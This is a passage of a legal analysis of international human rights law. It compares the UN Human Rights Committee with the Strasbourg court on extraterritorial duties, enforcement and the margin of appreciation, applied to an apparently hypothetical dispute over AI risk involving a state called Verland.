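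The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, also interprets the duty more broadly than Strasbourg does. Under its General Comment No. 36, states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. On this reading, the United States would owe a duty to people in Verland, but the US government has rejected the Committee's view that the Covenant protects people outside its territory. It would have more trouble claiming ignorance of the danger, since a 2023 White House research plan listed "existential risk" from advanced AI among the long-term risks.

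Enforcement under the Covenant is much weaker than in Strasbourg. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about states that have accepted a separate protocol, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has done. The United States does allow complaints to the Committee from other states that have accepted the same procedure, but no state is known to have ever brought one. The Committee's conclusions are not legally binding in the way a Strasbourg judgment is.

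The Human Rights Committee has also mostly rejected the margin of appreciation. It allowed Finland "a certain margin of discretion" over broadcasting and public morals in *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982). But in *Länsman v. Finland* (1994), about quarrying on land where Sami herders kept reindeer, it held that a state's freedom to encourage business depends on its obligations under the Covenant, not on a margin of appreciation. It took the same position on freedom of expression in 2011. A government therefore could not expect the Committee to adopt Strasbourg's division between a narrow margin for goals and a wide one for means.

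The difference may be smaller in practice than it appears. The herders in *Länsman* lost, partly because the quarrying had been limited and the authorities had consulted them. General Comment No. 36 requires reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden, which leaves states some choice even without a margin of appreciation. The association also could not use the Committee's position to defeat Verland's claim to a margin in Strasbourg, because the European Court of Human Rights does not consider itself bound by other bodies' interpretations of similar treaties.
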